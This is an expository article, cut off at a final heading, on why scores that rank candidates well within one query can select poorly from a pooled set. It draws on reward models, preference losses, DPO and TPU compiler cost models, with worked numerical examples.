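# Comparing scores across queries: why a good ranker can select badly from a pool

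## Ranking within a query and choosing from a pool

In machine learning, a scorer is a model or formula that takes a context and an item and returns one number for how good the item is in that context. Search engines score documents for a search request, translation systems score possible translations of a sentence, and game-playing programs score moves from a position. The context is the *query*, the items that compete in it are its *candidates*, and the candidates of many queries together form a *pool*. People use scores to choose either the best candidate for one query or the best candidates in the pool, regardless of query. A scorer can be excellent for the first purpose and poor for the second, which matters to anyone who filters responses, curates training data or sets a quality threshold.

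Reward models are a good example. A reward model is a neural network that scores a chatbot's responses, so the query is the user's prompt and the candidates are different responses to it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual training method. People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and the model is trained to score the preferred response higher. The trained model then stands in for the human raters. A developer can use its scores to train the chatbot, or can sample n responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling.

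Best-of-n sampling only ever compares responses to one prompt. Rejection sampling can go either way. Here a developer generates several responses to each of many prompts, scores them all, and trains the chatbot further on the winners alone. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays the scores out as a table with one row per prompt and gives two rules for picking winners: take the top score in every row, or take the K top scores in the whole table. The book's worked example has five prompts with four responses each. The first rule keeps the row winners, which score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. With K = 5, the second rule keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so the third prompt gets two places and the fifth gets none. (For a single prompt and K = 1 the two rules coincide.)

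If the reward model had scored every response to the fifth prompt 0.3 higher, the ranking within that row would not change, and the first rule would pick the same five responses. The second rule would now keep two responses to the fifth prompt, only one to the third, and none to the first.

*Pooled selection* means choosing the responses with the K highest scores in a pool, or every response that scores above one threshold. *Retention* is the fraction of the pool that is kept, and *selected quality* is the mean quality of the kept responses, by some measure other than the scorer's own. That measure must also allow comparisons across queries. Asking people which of two poems they prefer, for example, doesn't show whether the better poem beats a mediocre answer about taxes. Rating every response on one fixed scale is an attempt to make that comparison possible.

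*Within-query accuracy* is the share of candidate pairs for the same query that the scorer puts in the right order. Accuracy is the usual measure of reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built an accuracy benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and found that results on it correlate highly with how well the models perform in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. But as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*, common benchmarks compare responses only within the same prompt, while developers also use reward models to select training data across prompts.

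### Offset, scale and comparability

Write r(x,y) for the score of candidate y for query x. Build a second scorer r' by adding an amount c(x) that may vary from query to query but is the same for all candidates of one query:

r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)

The amount c(x) is an *offset*. For two candidates y₁ and y₂ of the same query,

r'(x,y₁) − r'(x,y₂) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

because c(x) occurs in both terms and cancels. Every comparison within a query therefore comes out the same under r and r', and so do the full ranking, the best-of-n choice and the within-query accuracy. It follows that no test confined to such comparisons can tell the two scorers apart, however many queries it covers.

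For candidates of two different queries, x₁ and x₂, the offsets stay in:

r'(x₁,y₁) − r'(x₂,y₂) = r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂) + c(x₁) − c(x₂)

The extra term c(x₁) − c(x₂) can have any size and either sign, so it can reverse the comparison. It vanishes if the two queries have the same offset, which is why adding 10 to every score in the pool doesn't change any comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that human preferences between responses to one prompt fit r and r' equally well, so training on them does not determine c(x).

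Score differences can also stretch or shrink from one query to the next. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) work on document search, where a language model compares the documents for one query with each other and the comparisons yield a score for each document. To put all queries on a shared scale, they multiply each score by a positive factor, the *query-level scale*, and add an offset. Both numbers may differ by query, but neither changes the order within a query. On NanoBEIR, a suite of 13 small search datasets, the fitted factor ran from 0.86 at the 5th percentile of queries to 2.72 at the 95th. The same score gap could thus represent a difference in relevance about three times as large on one query as on another.

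A scorer has *comparability* if equal scores mean equal quality, whichever query the candidates belong to. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-sample consistency and gives a practical reason to want it. A company that deploys a chatbot may want one threshold for filtering out unacceptable responses regardless of context. Comparability does not require any particular unit. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score in the pool, such as doubling them all, leaves the top 30 percent unchanged, though a fixed threshold would have to be adjusted in the same way.

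### Six answers to three prompts

A small example shows how much ranking answers within a prompt can differ from choosing answers from a pool. Three prompts have two answers each. The scorer gives every answer its exact true quality plus an offset of −1, 0 or +1 that depends on the prompt.

| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Offset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |
| A | A2 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.3 |
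| B | B1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | B2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | C1 | 0.3 | +1 | 1.3 |
| C | C2 | 0.1 | +1 | 1.1 |

The better answer has the higher score for every prompt, so within-query accuracy is 100 percent. But the three highest scores in the pool belong to C1, C2 and B1, whose mean quality is 0.33. Three answers drawn at random would average 0.50. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives a mean of 0.60, and the best possible three (A1, A2 and B1) average 0.73. Accepting every answer that scores above 0.5 does no better than taking the top three, because it selects the same answers.

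So a perfect record within queries does not license pooling. In this case a coin would have selected better than the scorer.

The damage depends on how large the offsets are relative to the real differences in quality. If the offsets are −k, 0 and +k instead of −1, 0 and +1, the pool still yields the best three answers while k is below 0.2, because no answer moves far enough to cross the cut. Between 0.2 and 0.4, C1 overtakes A2 and selected quality drops to 0.60. Above 0.4, C2 also overtakes A1 and selected quality stays at 0.33. The direction of the offsets matters at least as much as their size. If the signs are reversed, so that A gets +1 and C gets −1, the scores are just as far from comparable, but pooled selection returns the best three answers however large the offsets are. Comparability is enough to make pooling safe when the scores are accurate, but a particular selection can be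 correct without it.

A query-level scale can make selection worse even without offsets. Suppose we remove all the offsets and stretch the scores for C tenfold around their mean of 0.2, so that C1 scores 1.2 and C2 scores −0.8. Each prompt's mean score now equals its mean quality, and the order within each prompt is still right. The top three are C1, A1 and A2, with a mean quality of 0.63. The loss is smaller than before, but C1 has replaced B1 despite being half as good.

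A scorer can also select well from a pool while ranking badly within queries. If we score each answer by its true quality and then swap the two scores within each prompt, the worse answer always comes first and within-query accuracy is zero. The three highest scores belong to A2, A1 and B2, and the selected quality is 0.67, twice what the perfect ranker achieved. This scorer would be a terrible choice for best-of-n because it would return the worse answer to every prompt.

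A weaker version of this mirror case turns up in practice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the language model GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the top-scoring response captured only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have made. GPT-5 and the labels agreed mostly on which prompts had good responses overall. Unlike the swapped scorer, GPT-5 did not rank responses backwards. Part of its weakness within prompts came from coarse scoring, since it used only about 20 distinct values and about two thirds of the pairs ended in ties.

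### When an offset is real

The six-answer example assumes that the offsets are errors, but we can't assume that with a real scorer. Someone who saw only the six scores would find that the answers to C average 1.2 and the answers to A average −0.2, but could not tell whether C has better answers or just a higher offset. Answer quality does differ between prompts. A chatbot may handle a request for a capital city well every time and a request for a legal argument badly every time. In the example, the true qualities average 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 across the three prompts, so even a flawless scorer would give the prompts different means. Centering, which forces the means to be equal, would raise selected quality from 0.33 to 0.60 for the scorer with the bad offsets and lower it from 0.73 to 0.60 for the flawless one.

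How much response quality really differs between prompts depends on the pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Across 378 prompts with four rated responses each, 26 percent of the variance in ratings was between prompts (the *between-query share*). On the later dataset HelpSteer2, the share was close to zero. The datasets differ in where the responses came from, who rated them and how, so it is hard to say which difference explains the contrast. Still, a prompt with a high mean score has a fair chance of actually having better responses in HelpSteer, and a much smaller chance in HelpSteer2.

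Their training experiment on HelpSteer is the closest match to the six-answer example that uses actual reward models. They trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on the same ratings. They trained the first to match both the mean rating of each prompt's responses and the differences between those responses. They trained the second to match only the differences, which left its offsets free. On 1,123 new prompts, the second version ranked slightly better, ordering 76.1 percent of pairs correctly against 75.3 percent for the first. But when each version kept the top 30 percent of the pool, the responses selected by the second had a mean rating of 3.23, against 3.35 for the first. This gap had the same sign in all five paired training runs, and a smaller model showed the same reversal.

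These numbers are much less dramatic than 0.33 against 0.73. Random selection from that pool would have given 2.85 and sorting by the human ratings themselves 3.81, so even the version with free offsets selected far better than chance. The offsets in the six-answer example run directly against quality, and there is no reason to expect that of a trained network. In fact, the offsets of released reward models seem to rise with quality on HelpSteer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six of them on the 378 prompts, and keeping the top 30 percent by raw score gave mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for sorting by the ratings. Centering lowered the quality of the selected answers for all six models.

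## Which decisions compare queries, and what an offset costs them

An offset does harm only when a decision compares scores from different queries. Before testing a scorer for comparability, it therefore makes sense to check which changes to the scores would alter the decision. A *monotone change* applies a strictly increasing function to each query's scores, and the function can differ from query to query. Offsets and query-level scales are special cases, so a decision that survives every monotone change is safe from both.

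The table applies this test to the common uses of scores. A *policy* here is a system that produces responses, such as one version of a chatbot.

| Use of the scores | Does an offset alter the result? | Does a query-level scale? | Does a monotone change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n for one prompt | No | No | No |
| Labelling the better of two responses to one prompt | No | No | No |
| Two policies on the same prompts, by number of wins | No | No | No |
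| Two policies on the same prompts, by mean score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the top fraction of a pool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepting everything above one threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting a sampling budget across prompts by expected gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing sums of scores over the same queries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing sums of scores over different queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

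Best-of-n sampling returns whichever response scores highest for its prompt, and no monotone change can dislodge that response. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected quality of the chosen response as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

where N is the number of responses, u is a response's rank by score within its prompt (0 for the lowest, 1 for the highest) and Q(u) is the mean true quality at that rank. The score values themselves appear nowhere in the formula. Labelling pairs is just as safe, because the label records only which response scored higher. But anyone who then discards the pairs with a narrow margin makes the scale matter again. (Some reinforcement-learning methods protect themselves from offsets by subtracting the mean reward of each prompt's responses before they update the policy.)

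If two policies answer the same prompts, we can count how often each one gets the higher score, which requires only the order of scores within each prompt. Comparing their mean scores is a little riskier. Each prompt's offset cancels because both policies answer it, but prompts whose scores span a wider range carry more weight in the mean. If the policies answer different prompts, the offsets don't cancel. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five chatbots different mixes of prompts in 20 random assignments and ranked them by mean score. With some reward models, the ranking always matched the one on the full set of prompts, while with others it differed in as many as 12 of the 20.

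Keeping the top fraction of a pool means comparing candidates near the cutoff with candidates for other queries, so changing the scores for just one query can alter which candidates are kept. The same is true of RAFT, a method that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own best-scored responses, when it ranks responses in a single pool rather than within each prompt. It is also true of a search program that explores the highest-valued positions first.

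The share of candidates that a fixed threshold accepts can also change from one dataset to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30 percent of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. For five of their six reward models, the same threshold kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half and 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may come from better responses in HelpSteer2, but a developer who expected to keep 30 percent would still end up with 1.5 to 2 times as many responses as planned.

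Splitting a sampling budget across prompts also compares queries, though less obviously. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of extra responses to allocate and wants to use them on the prompts where they help most. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, for normally distributed scores with mean zero, the expected score of the best of N responses is the standard deviation times a multiplier that depends only on N. If the mean isn't zero, we add it to this product. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the multiplier at about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16, so going from 4 to 16 responses adds 0.74 standard deviations. An offset doesn't change this gain, because the prompt's mean score cancels out. But the gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so if a prompt's scores are stretched twofold, the extra responses appear to help twice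 as much.

The same reasoning covers a budget split between cheap and expensive models. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) predict the reward that each of five language models would earn on a prompt, subtract a penalty proportional to the model's computing cost, and send the prompt to the model with the best result. All five predictions concern the same prompt, so its offset cancels. But the scale still affects whether a predicted advantage outweighs the penalty, so prompts with stretched scores go to the expensive model more often. A rule such as "keep sampling until a response scores above 2" does depend on the offset, because it uses a global threshold.

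Offsets are easiest to misjudge in sums. If every total includes the same queries, the offsets add the same amount to each total and cancel in the comparison. A query-level scale still matters, unless we can choose each query's candidate independently, in which case the best total consists of each query's best candidate, as in best-of-n. If the totals cover different queries, the offsets don't generally cancel. Even an offset that is identical for all queries can change the result, because one total may have more terms than another.

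### A compiler that needed both kinds of score

This difference came up in work on XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning programs. XLA translates programs for particular chips, including the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designed for machine learning. It merges a program's operations into groups called *kernels*, which the chip runs one after another, so the program's runtime is the sum of its kernels' runtimes. In *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units*, which first appeared in 2020, Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to predict kernel runtimes and tried them on two decisions.

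The first decision was the choice of tile size. A kernel's data may not fit into the chip's small fast memory, so the kernel computes its output in pieces called tiles, and the compiler has to pick their size. The kernel is the query, and its 2 to 500,000 possible tile sizes are the candidates. Only the order of the candidates matters, so a model that predicts every runtime of one kernel ten times too high still picks the fastest tile size.

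The other decision was fusion, or which operations to merge. Different choices divide the same program into different kernels, so the compiler has to add up the predicted runtimes for each version and compare the totals. If one version has a single kernel that takes 9 microseconds and another has two kernels that take 4 and 3, the second is faster by 2 microseconds. But if the model overestimates every kernel by 3 microseconds, it predicts 12 for the first version and 13 for the second, and the compiler picks the slower one. Adding the same amount to every score in a pool would not change which items are selected.

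XLA already had a hand-tuned formula for choosing tile sizes. It estimates how long a kernel takes to move its data and how long it takes to compute, and uses the larger estimate. Its estimates for different types of kernel were on different scales, which did not matter when XLA compared only tile sizes for one kernel. To use the formula for fusion, Kaufman and colleagues had to multiply its output by a coefficient for each type of kernel. To get each coefficient, they ran every test program once with the default fusion and divided the actual runtime of all the program's kernels of that type by the estimated runtime.

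The coefficients therefore came from the test programs, which should have favoured the formula. Its runtime estimates were still off by a geometric mean of 31.1 percent, against 4.5 percent for the learned model, across eight programs and counting only kernels that run for at least 5 microseconds. An error of 323 percent on one program, WaveRNN, raised the formula's average, but the medians are nearly as far apart, at 24.0 percent for the formula and 3.0 percent for the learned model.

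The formula chose tile sizes nearly as well as the learned model. Its choices made programs 6.1 percent slower than the best available tiles, compared with 3.7 percent for the learned model. These slowdowns aren't directly comparable to the fusion errors, which measure how far off the predictions were. Still, a formula could work quite well for choosing tile sizes and need correction for fusion decisions.

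Kaufman and colleagues also tested on programs they had picked for being unlike the training data. For one of these, Feats2Wave, the formula ordered the kernels better than the learned model, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.59. Yet its runtime predictions were off by 72.4 percent, against 9.6 percent for the learned model. The formula was therefore the better choice for ordering the kernels, and the learned model for summing their runtimes.

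The two decisions also called for different training. The team trained the tile-size network to put pairs of tile sizes in the right order, and the fusion network to match the logarithm of the runtime. Training the tile-size network to match runtimes instead raised the time lost from 6.8 to 17.7 percent. Extra inputs that describe a kernel as a whole, such as its number of arithmetic operations, cut the fusion error from 10.2 to 5.2 percent but the tile-size loss only from 6.8 to 6.3 percent. That makes sense, because these inputs are the same for every tile size of a kernel and mostly help to tell kernels apart.

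Later work mostly kept to ranking. Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2023) report in *TpuGraphs* that Google tunes the tile sizes of its most heavily used kernels every day, which saves about 2 percent of its total TPU time. A learned model picks a shortlist of tile sizes for each kernel, and the tuner times those on real chips. The tuner makes the final choice by measured time, so the model only has to rank well enough to get a good tile size onto the shortlist. *COGNATE* (2025), which presents a cost model for programs with sparse data, also uses pairs for training and cites the 2021 result as a reason.

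For decisions about a whole program, Phothilimthana and colleagues avoid the sum by treating the program as a single query and each complete way of laying out its data in memory as a candidate. This makes the ranking harder. The programs average more than 7,700 operations, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual runtimes on new programs was only 0.21 to 0.53, depending on the collection.

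More recently, language models have started to write the kernels themselves. *JAXBench* (2026) scores each new kernel by its speedup over the version that XLA produces. Dividing by each kernel's own baseline puts all kernels on one scale, but that scale measures relative improvement. The best speedup on RetNet Retention was 9.62 times, from a baseline of 13.04 milliseconds, which saves 11.7 milliseconds per run. The best on Flex Attention was 4.01 times, from a baseline of 36.81 milliseconds, which saves 27.6. If both kernels run equally often, the Flex Attention speedup saves more than twice as much time, even though it is smaller.

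### The price of an offset

For pooled selection we can work out what an offset costs. Let u be the true quality of a candidate and s its score, and suppose the two are jointly normal across the pool. The expected quality of a candidate with score s is then a straight line:

E[u | s] = mean(u) + (cov(u,s) / var(s)) · (s − mean(s))

If we keep the fraction q with the highest scores, their mean score lies i(q) standard deviations above the mean of the pool. Here i(q) = φ(z)/q, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and z is the cutoff that leaves a fraction q above it. Substituting this into the line gives the gain in quality over the pool mean:

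gain = i(q) · cov(u,s) / sd(s)

Animal breeders have long used this calculation to predict how much a herd improves when only the best animals reproduce. They call i(q) the selection intensity. It is 1.16 for the top 30 percent, and a table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix* gives 1.755 for the top 10 percent and 2.665 for the top 1 percent.

The gain also equals i(q) times the correlation between u and s times the standard deviation of u. This correlation is across the whole pool, and within-query accuracy does not appear in the formula.

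If a scorer is perfect (s = u) and quality has a variance of 1, keeping the top 30 percent gains 1.16. Adding an offset that is independent of quality and has a variance of 3 leaves the ranking within each query perfect and the covariance of u and s at 1. But it raises the standard deviation of s from 1 to 2, which halves the gain to 0.58. The gain would be 0.82 with an offset variance of 1, and 0.39 with a variance of 8.

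The developer could try to make up the loss by keeping a smaller share of the pool. With the offset in place, a gain of 1.16 would require an i(q) of 2.32, which means keeping about 2.6 percent of the pool instead of 30 percent.

An offset that is independent of quality can only shrink the gain toward zero, the level of random selection. Selection does worse than random, as in the six-answer example, only if the offset tends to fall as quality rises. The covariance of quality and score is the variance of quality plus the covariance of quality and offset. In that example the two terms are 0.07 and −0.20, so the sum is negative. An offset that rises with quality can reduce the gain only slightly.

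We can also apply the formula roughly to the HelpSteer training experiment. Compared with random selection, sorting by the human ratings gained 0.96 points, the model trained on prompt means gained 0.50, and the model with free offsets gained 0.38. If the ratings were normally distributed, the two models' scores would correlate with them at 0.52 and 0.39 across the pool. Adding an independent offset to the better model's scores would produce the same drop if the offset's variance were about 0.7 times that of the scores. I would treat 0.7 as an order-of-magnitude estimate at most, because ratings from 0 to 4 aren't normally distributed and the two networks differ in more than their offsets.

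A query-level scale can reduce the gain much less than an offset does. Suppose quality has the same normal distribution for every query, and the scores of half the queries are stretched threefold around their mean, roughly the range that Schmidt and colleagues fitted on search data. Keeping the top 30 percent then takes 39 percent of the candidates from the stretched queries and 21 percent from the others, and the gain drops from 1.16 to 1.12. Even at 1 percent retention, where nearly everything kept comes from the stretched half, the gain only drops from 2.67 to 2.42. The losses are small because the extra places go to the stretched queries' best candidates, which are still good.

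### Noisy queries and the optimizer's curse

That last point fails if the scores of some queries spread out because they are noisy. For example, a language model used as a judge may score arithmetic responses consistently but poems erratically. Even if its scores for poems were right on average, with no offset, mediocre poems could still fill the top of the pool.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the underlying effect for business decisions. In its example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates their values with independent normal errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. With 16 worthless candidates, the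 highest score averages 1.77 times the standard deviation of the noise. The top score therefore averages about 3.5 for a query whose noise has a standard deviation of 2, and about 0.9 for a query where it is 0.5, although neither query has a candidate worth keeping.

Now suppose quality does vary, with mean 0 and variance 1 for every query. The scorer is exact for half the queries and adds independent noise with mean 0 and variance 3 to each score for the other half, so the noisy scores have a standard deviation of 2. If we keep the top 5 percent of the pool, the cutoff is about 2.6. Only 0.4 percent of the exactly scored candidates score above it, compared with 9.6 percent of the noisy ones, so more than 95 percent of the candidates we keep come from the noisy half. The mean quality of all the candidates we keep is 0.98, whereas a scorer that was exact for every query would give 2.06.

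The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each score toward the mean of the pool, and pulls harder the noisier the score is. *SAGE* (2026), a system that searches for better prompts, uses the standard factor

b = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of true quality and σ² is the variance of the noise. The shrunken score is the mean plus b times the distance from the mean. In the example, b is 1 for the exact scores and 1/4 for the noisy ones, so a noisy score of 4 counts for no more than an exact score of 1. Selecting the top 5 percent by shrunken scores reverses the proportions. We now keep 9.6 percent of the exactly scored candidates and 0.4 percent of the noisy ones, and the mean quality rises from 0.98 to 1.76. At 30 percent retention the improvement is much smaller, from 0.83 to 0.88, because a lenient cutoff doesn't depend as much on extreme scores.

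If the noise is the same for all candidates of a query, shrinkage is a query-level scale and doesn't change the ranking within the query. If the noise is also the same for all queries, then so is b, and the pool keeps the same candidates as it would without shrinkage. Shrinkage then only corrects our estimate of how good they are.

Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and scored the rewrites on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the best rewrite's measured advantage over the others was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced this error to 0.6 points. But better estimates didn't guarantee better choices, since none of the stricter acceptance rules they tried, including one that used shrinkage, beat accepting the best-scoring rewrite whenever it scored above the current instruction.

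In their model, noise can also produce an offset. All four rewrites are compared with the same current instruction on the same items, so if that instruction scored too high by chance, all four measured gains are too low by the same amount. This shared error is an offset, so it cannot change which rewrite looks best, but it can change whether the best one's measured gain is above zero.

To shrink scores query by query, we need to estimate the noise for each query. One option is to score every response several times and measure how much the scores vary. This only catches errors that change between runs, so a judge that misreads a prompt the same way every time will look perfectly reliable.

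Noise does the most damage when it is greatest among low-quality responses. Gui and colleagues prove for best-of-n that if the noise is normal and its variance peaks at one level of true quality, the expected quality of the chosen response approaches that level as n grows. If the worst responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-n with a large n therefore does worse than random choice. The same calculation applies to selecting from a pool as the fraction kept shrinks. In their simulations with this kind of noise, quality eventually fell in four of six settings, and in one of those the scorer still had a rank accuracy of 0.83. On real responses they rarely found such a decline, and only in code generation, so it is a risk to check for but not the usual result.

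A clear example of the curse has since appeared in the compiler literature. *Tensor Seeks Layout* (Eisenhofer, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies how a compiler for Amazon's Trainium chips should arrange data in memory. The cost model predicts an arrangement's cost by adding up the costs of all the operations, plus the cost of converting data wherever two neighbouring operations need different arrangements. Given two arrangements of one program, the model correctly predicted which would run faster, or that they would tie, in 87 percent of cases. The team then used a solver to find the arrangement with the lowest predicted cost.

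On 8 of 12 conventional language and speech models, the solver's arrangement was at least as fast as every alternative. But on the image model ResNet-50, it took 63.9 million cycles, while the arrangement chosen by the compiler's hand-written rules took 20.9 million. The cost model underestimates some of the data transfers that conversions cause, so a solver that searches every possible arrangement will find the ones whose costs are most underestimated. The hand-written rules consider only conventional arrangements, where such errors are smaller. The predicted costs of their arrangements were on average within 3 percent of the solver's optimum, so the errors could easily outweigh any gain from a better search.

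## What a scorer's training fixes and what it leaves free

We can often tell from a scorer's training objective whether to expect its scores to be comparable across queries. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly they fit the data. If adding the same offset to all of a query's scores leaves the loss unchanged, no amount of data can determine that offset. If the loss does change, training pulls the scores toward some level, and we can ask what that level means.

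### Losses that leave the offset free

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and makes the odds of winning a comparison equal to the ratio of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, writes each strength as the exponential of a score, so the probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is

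P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂)))

An offset multiplies all three exponentials by exp(c(x)), and this factor cancels. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(x,y₁)) turns the fraction into σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For a pair in which the raters preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

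Scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.31, and so do scores of 102 and 101. More comparisons for the same prompt don't determine c(x). The raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and c(x) cancels in all of them.

This also shows in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the scores. Its two components are equal and opposite, so the loss pushes the preferred score up as hard as it pushes the other down and doesn't push their mean either way. In a neural network the mean still drifts, because all scores depend on the same weights and an update for one prompt moves the scores for others.

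The loss constrains the gaps between scores. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73 percent of raters preferring the higher-scored response, and a gap of 2 to 88 percent. The gaps therefore measure agreement among raters, which is not quite the same as difference in quality. If nearly all raters prefer a letter without a typo to the same letter with one, the gap should be large even though the two letters are almost equally good.

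Most datasets record a single verdict per pair, so they don't show the level of agreement. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer the strength of each preference from other clues, such as how quickly the annotator answered or how many annotators agreed. They rank comparisons by these clues and train the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. Ranking comparisons from different prompts together helps put their gaps on a common scale. But the loss still contains only score differences, so the offsets stay free. They also stay free in the loss variant that Meta used for Llama 2, which requires a larger gap where raters expressed a stronger preference.

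Search engines often learn from whole lists of documents. If document i for a query has score sᵢ and relevance label yᵢ, the listwise softmax loss is

loss = −Σᵢ yᵢ · log( exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

Adding c to all the scores multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c), so the loss doesn't change. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) calls such losses translation-invariant and points out that they can cause trouble in distillation, where a new network learns from the scores of an old one. A network trained to match those scores exactly would have to match their arbitrary constants too. Reward models can also learn from full rankings of K responses, with a loss that applies the softmax first to all K responses, then to those left after removing the best, and so on. The constant cancels at each stage, and for K = 2 the result is the Bradley-Terry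 loss.

### The term that direct preference optimization drops

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained chatbot still defines a score for every response, called the *implicit reward*, so it can serve as a scorer.

The derivation starts from the usual aim of reinforcement learning for chatbots, which is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives response y, the best possible policy is

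π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses. It is called the partition function, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over all possible responses. But β · log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so this offset cancels when we put the expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO depends on this cancellation, which leaves only the first term, the implicit reward.

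Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives one of two responses to each prompt, with equal probability.

| Prompt | Response | Reward | log Z | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| A | A2 | 1 | 2.43 | −1.43 |
| B | B1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| B | B2 | −1 | 0.43 | −1.43 |

A2 and B1 have the same reward, but their implicit rewards differ by 2. A1 and B1 have the same implicit reward, although A1's reward is 2 points higher. The implicit reward measures how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference model. Responses therefore have implicit rewards near zero both for a prompt that the reference model always answers well and for one that it always answers badly.

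So the ideal DPO policy has a definite level, but that level removes differences in overall quality between prompts, much as centering does. A real policy may not have that level on the responses we score. If training halves the probability of both responses in a pair and moves the lost probability to responses outside the dataset, the loss stays the same while both implicit rewards fall by β · log 2.

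### Losses that fix a level

The simplest way to fix the level is to have people rate each response and train the scorer to predict the ratings. With squared error, the loss for one response is (r − h)², where h is its rating. Call the errors for one prompt's responses eⱼ and their mean ē. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average loss for the prompt into two parts:

mean of eⱼ² = mean of (eⱼ − ē)² + ē²

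An offset c leaves the first part alone and changes the second to (ē + c)², which is smallest when c = −ē. Regression therefore pulls the mean score for each prompt toward its mean rating. (In the HelpSteer training experiment, the version with free offsets lacked exactly this second part.)

Squared error treats the step from a rating of 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. *Ordinal regression* drops that assumption and learns a threshold θₖ for each step:

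P(rating above k) = σ(r(x,y) − θₖ)

An offset for one prompt now changes the predicted ratings for that prompt, so the data can determine it. The loss stays the same only if we shift all scores and all thresholds by the same amount, which doesn't affect any comparison. This depends on prompts sharing the thresholds. If each prompt had its own set, we could shift them along with that prompt's scores, and the offset would be free again. WildReward, which aims for a single global threshold, is trained with shared thresholds.

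Labels with an objective meaning are safer still. Lambert describes *outcome reward models*, which learn from answers labelled correct or incorrect and predict the probability that an answer is correct. A well-calibrated prediction of 0.8 means the same for an algebra problem as for a geometry problem. But a developer can turn those labels into pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem, and train a Bradley-Terry model on them. This discards the information that made scores comparable across problems. A problem the chatbot nearly always solves and one it nearly always fails both supply the same kind of pair, so the success rate no longer enters the loss.

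We can also combine the two kinds of loss. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) notes that adding a pointwise loss to the listwise softmax loss ends the invariance, but the two losses push the scores toward different targets. Suppose users find two documents relevant with probability 0.5 and 0.1. The pointwise loss is lowest when each score is the logarithm of the document's odds, which puts the scores 2.20 apart. The softmax loss is lowest when the scores differ by the logarithm of 0.5/0.1, which is 1.61. The paper proposes changing the listwise loss so that both losses are lowest at the same scores, and the scorer no longer has to compromise between ranking the documents well and getting the level of their scores right.

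### What ratings assume about raters

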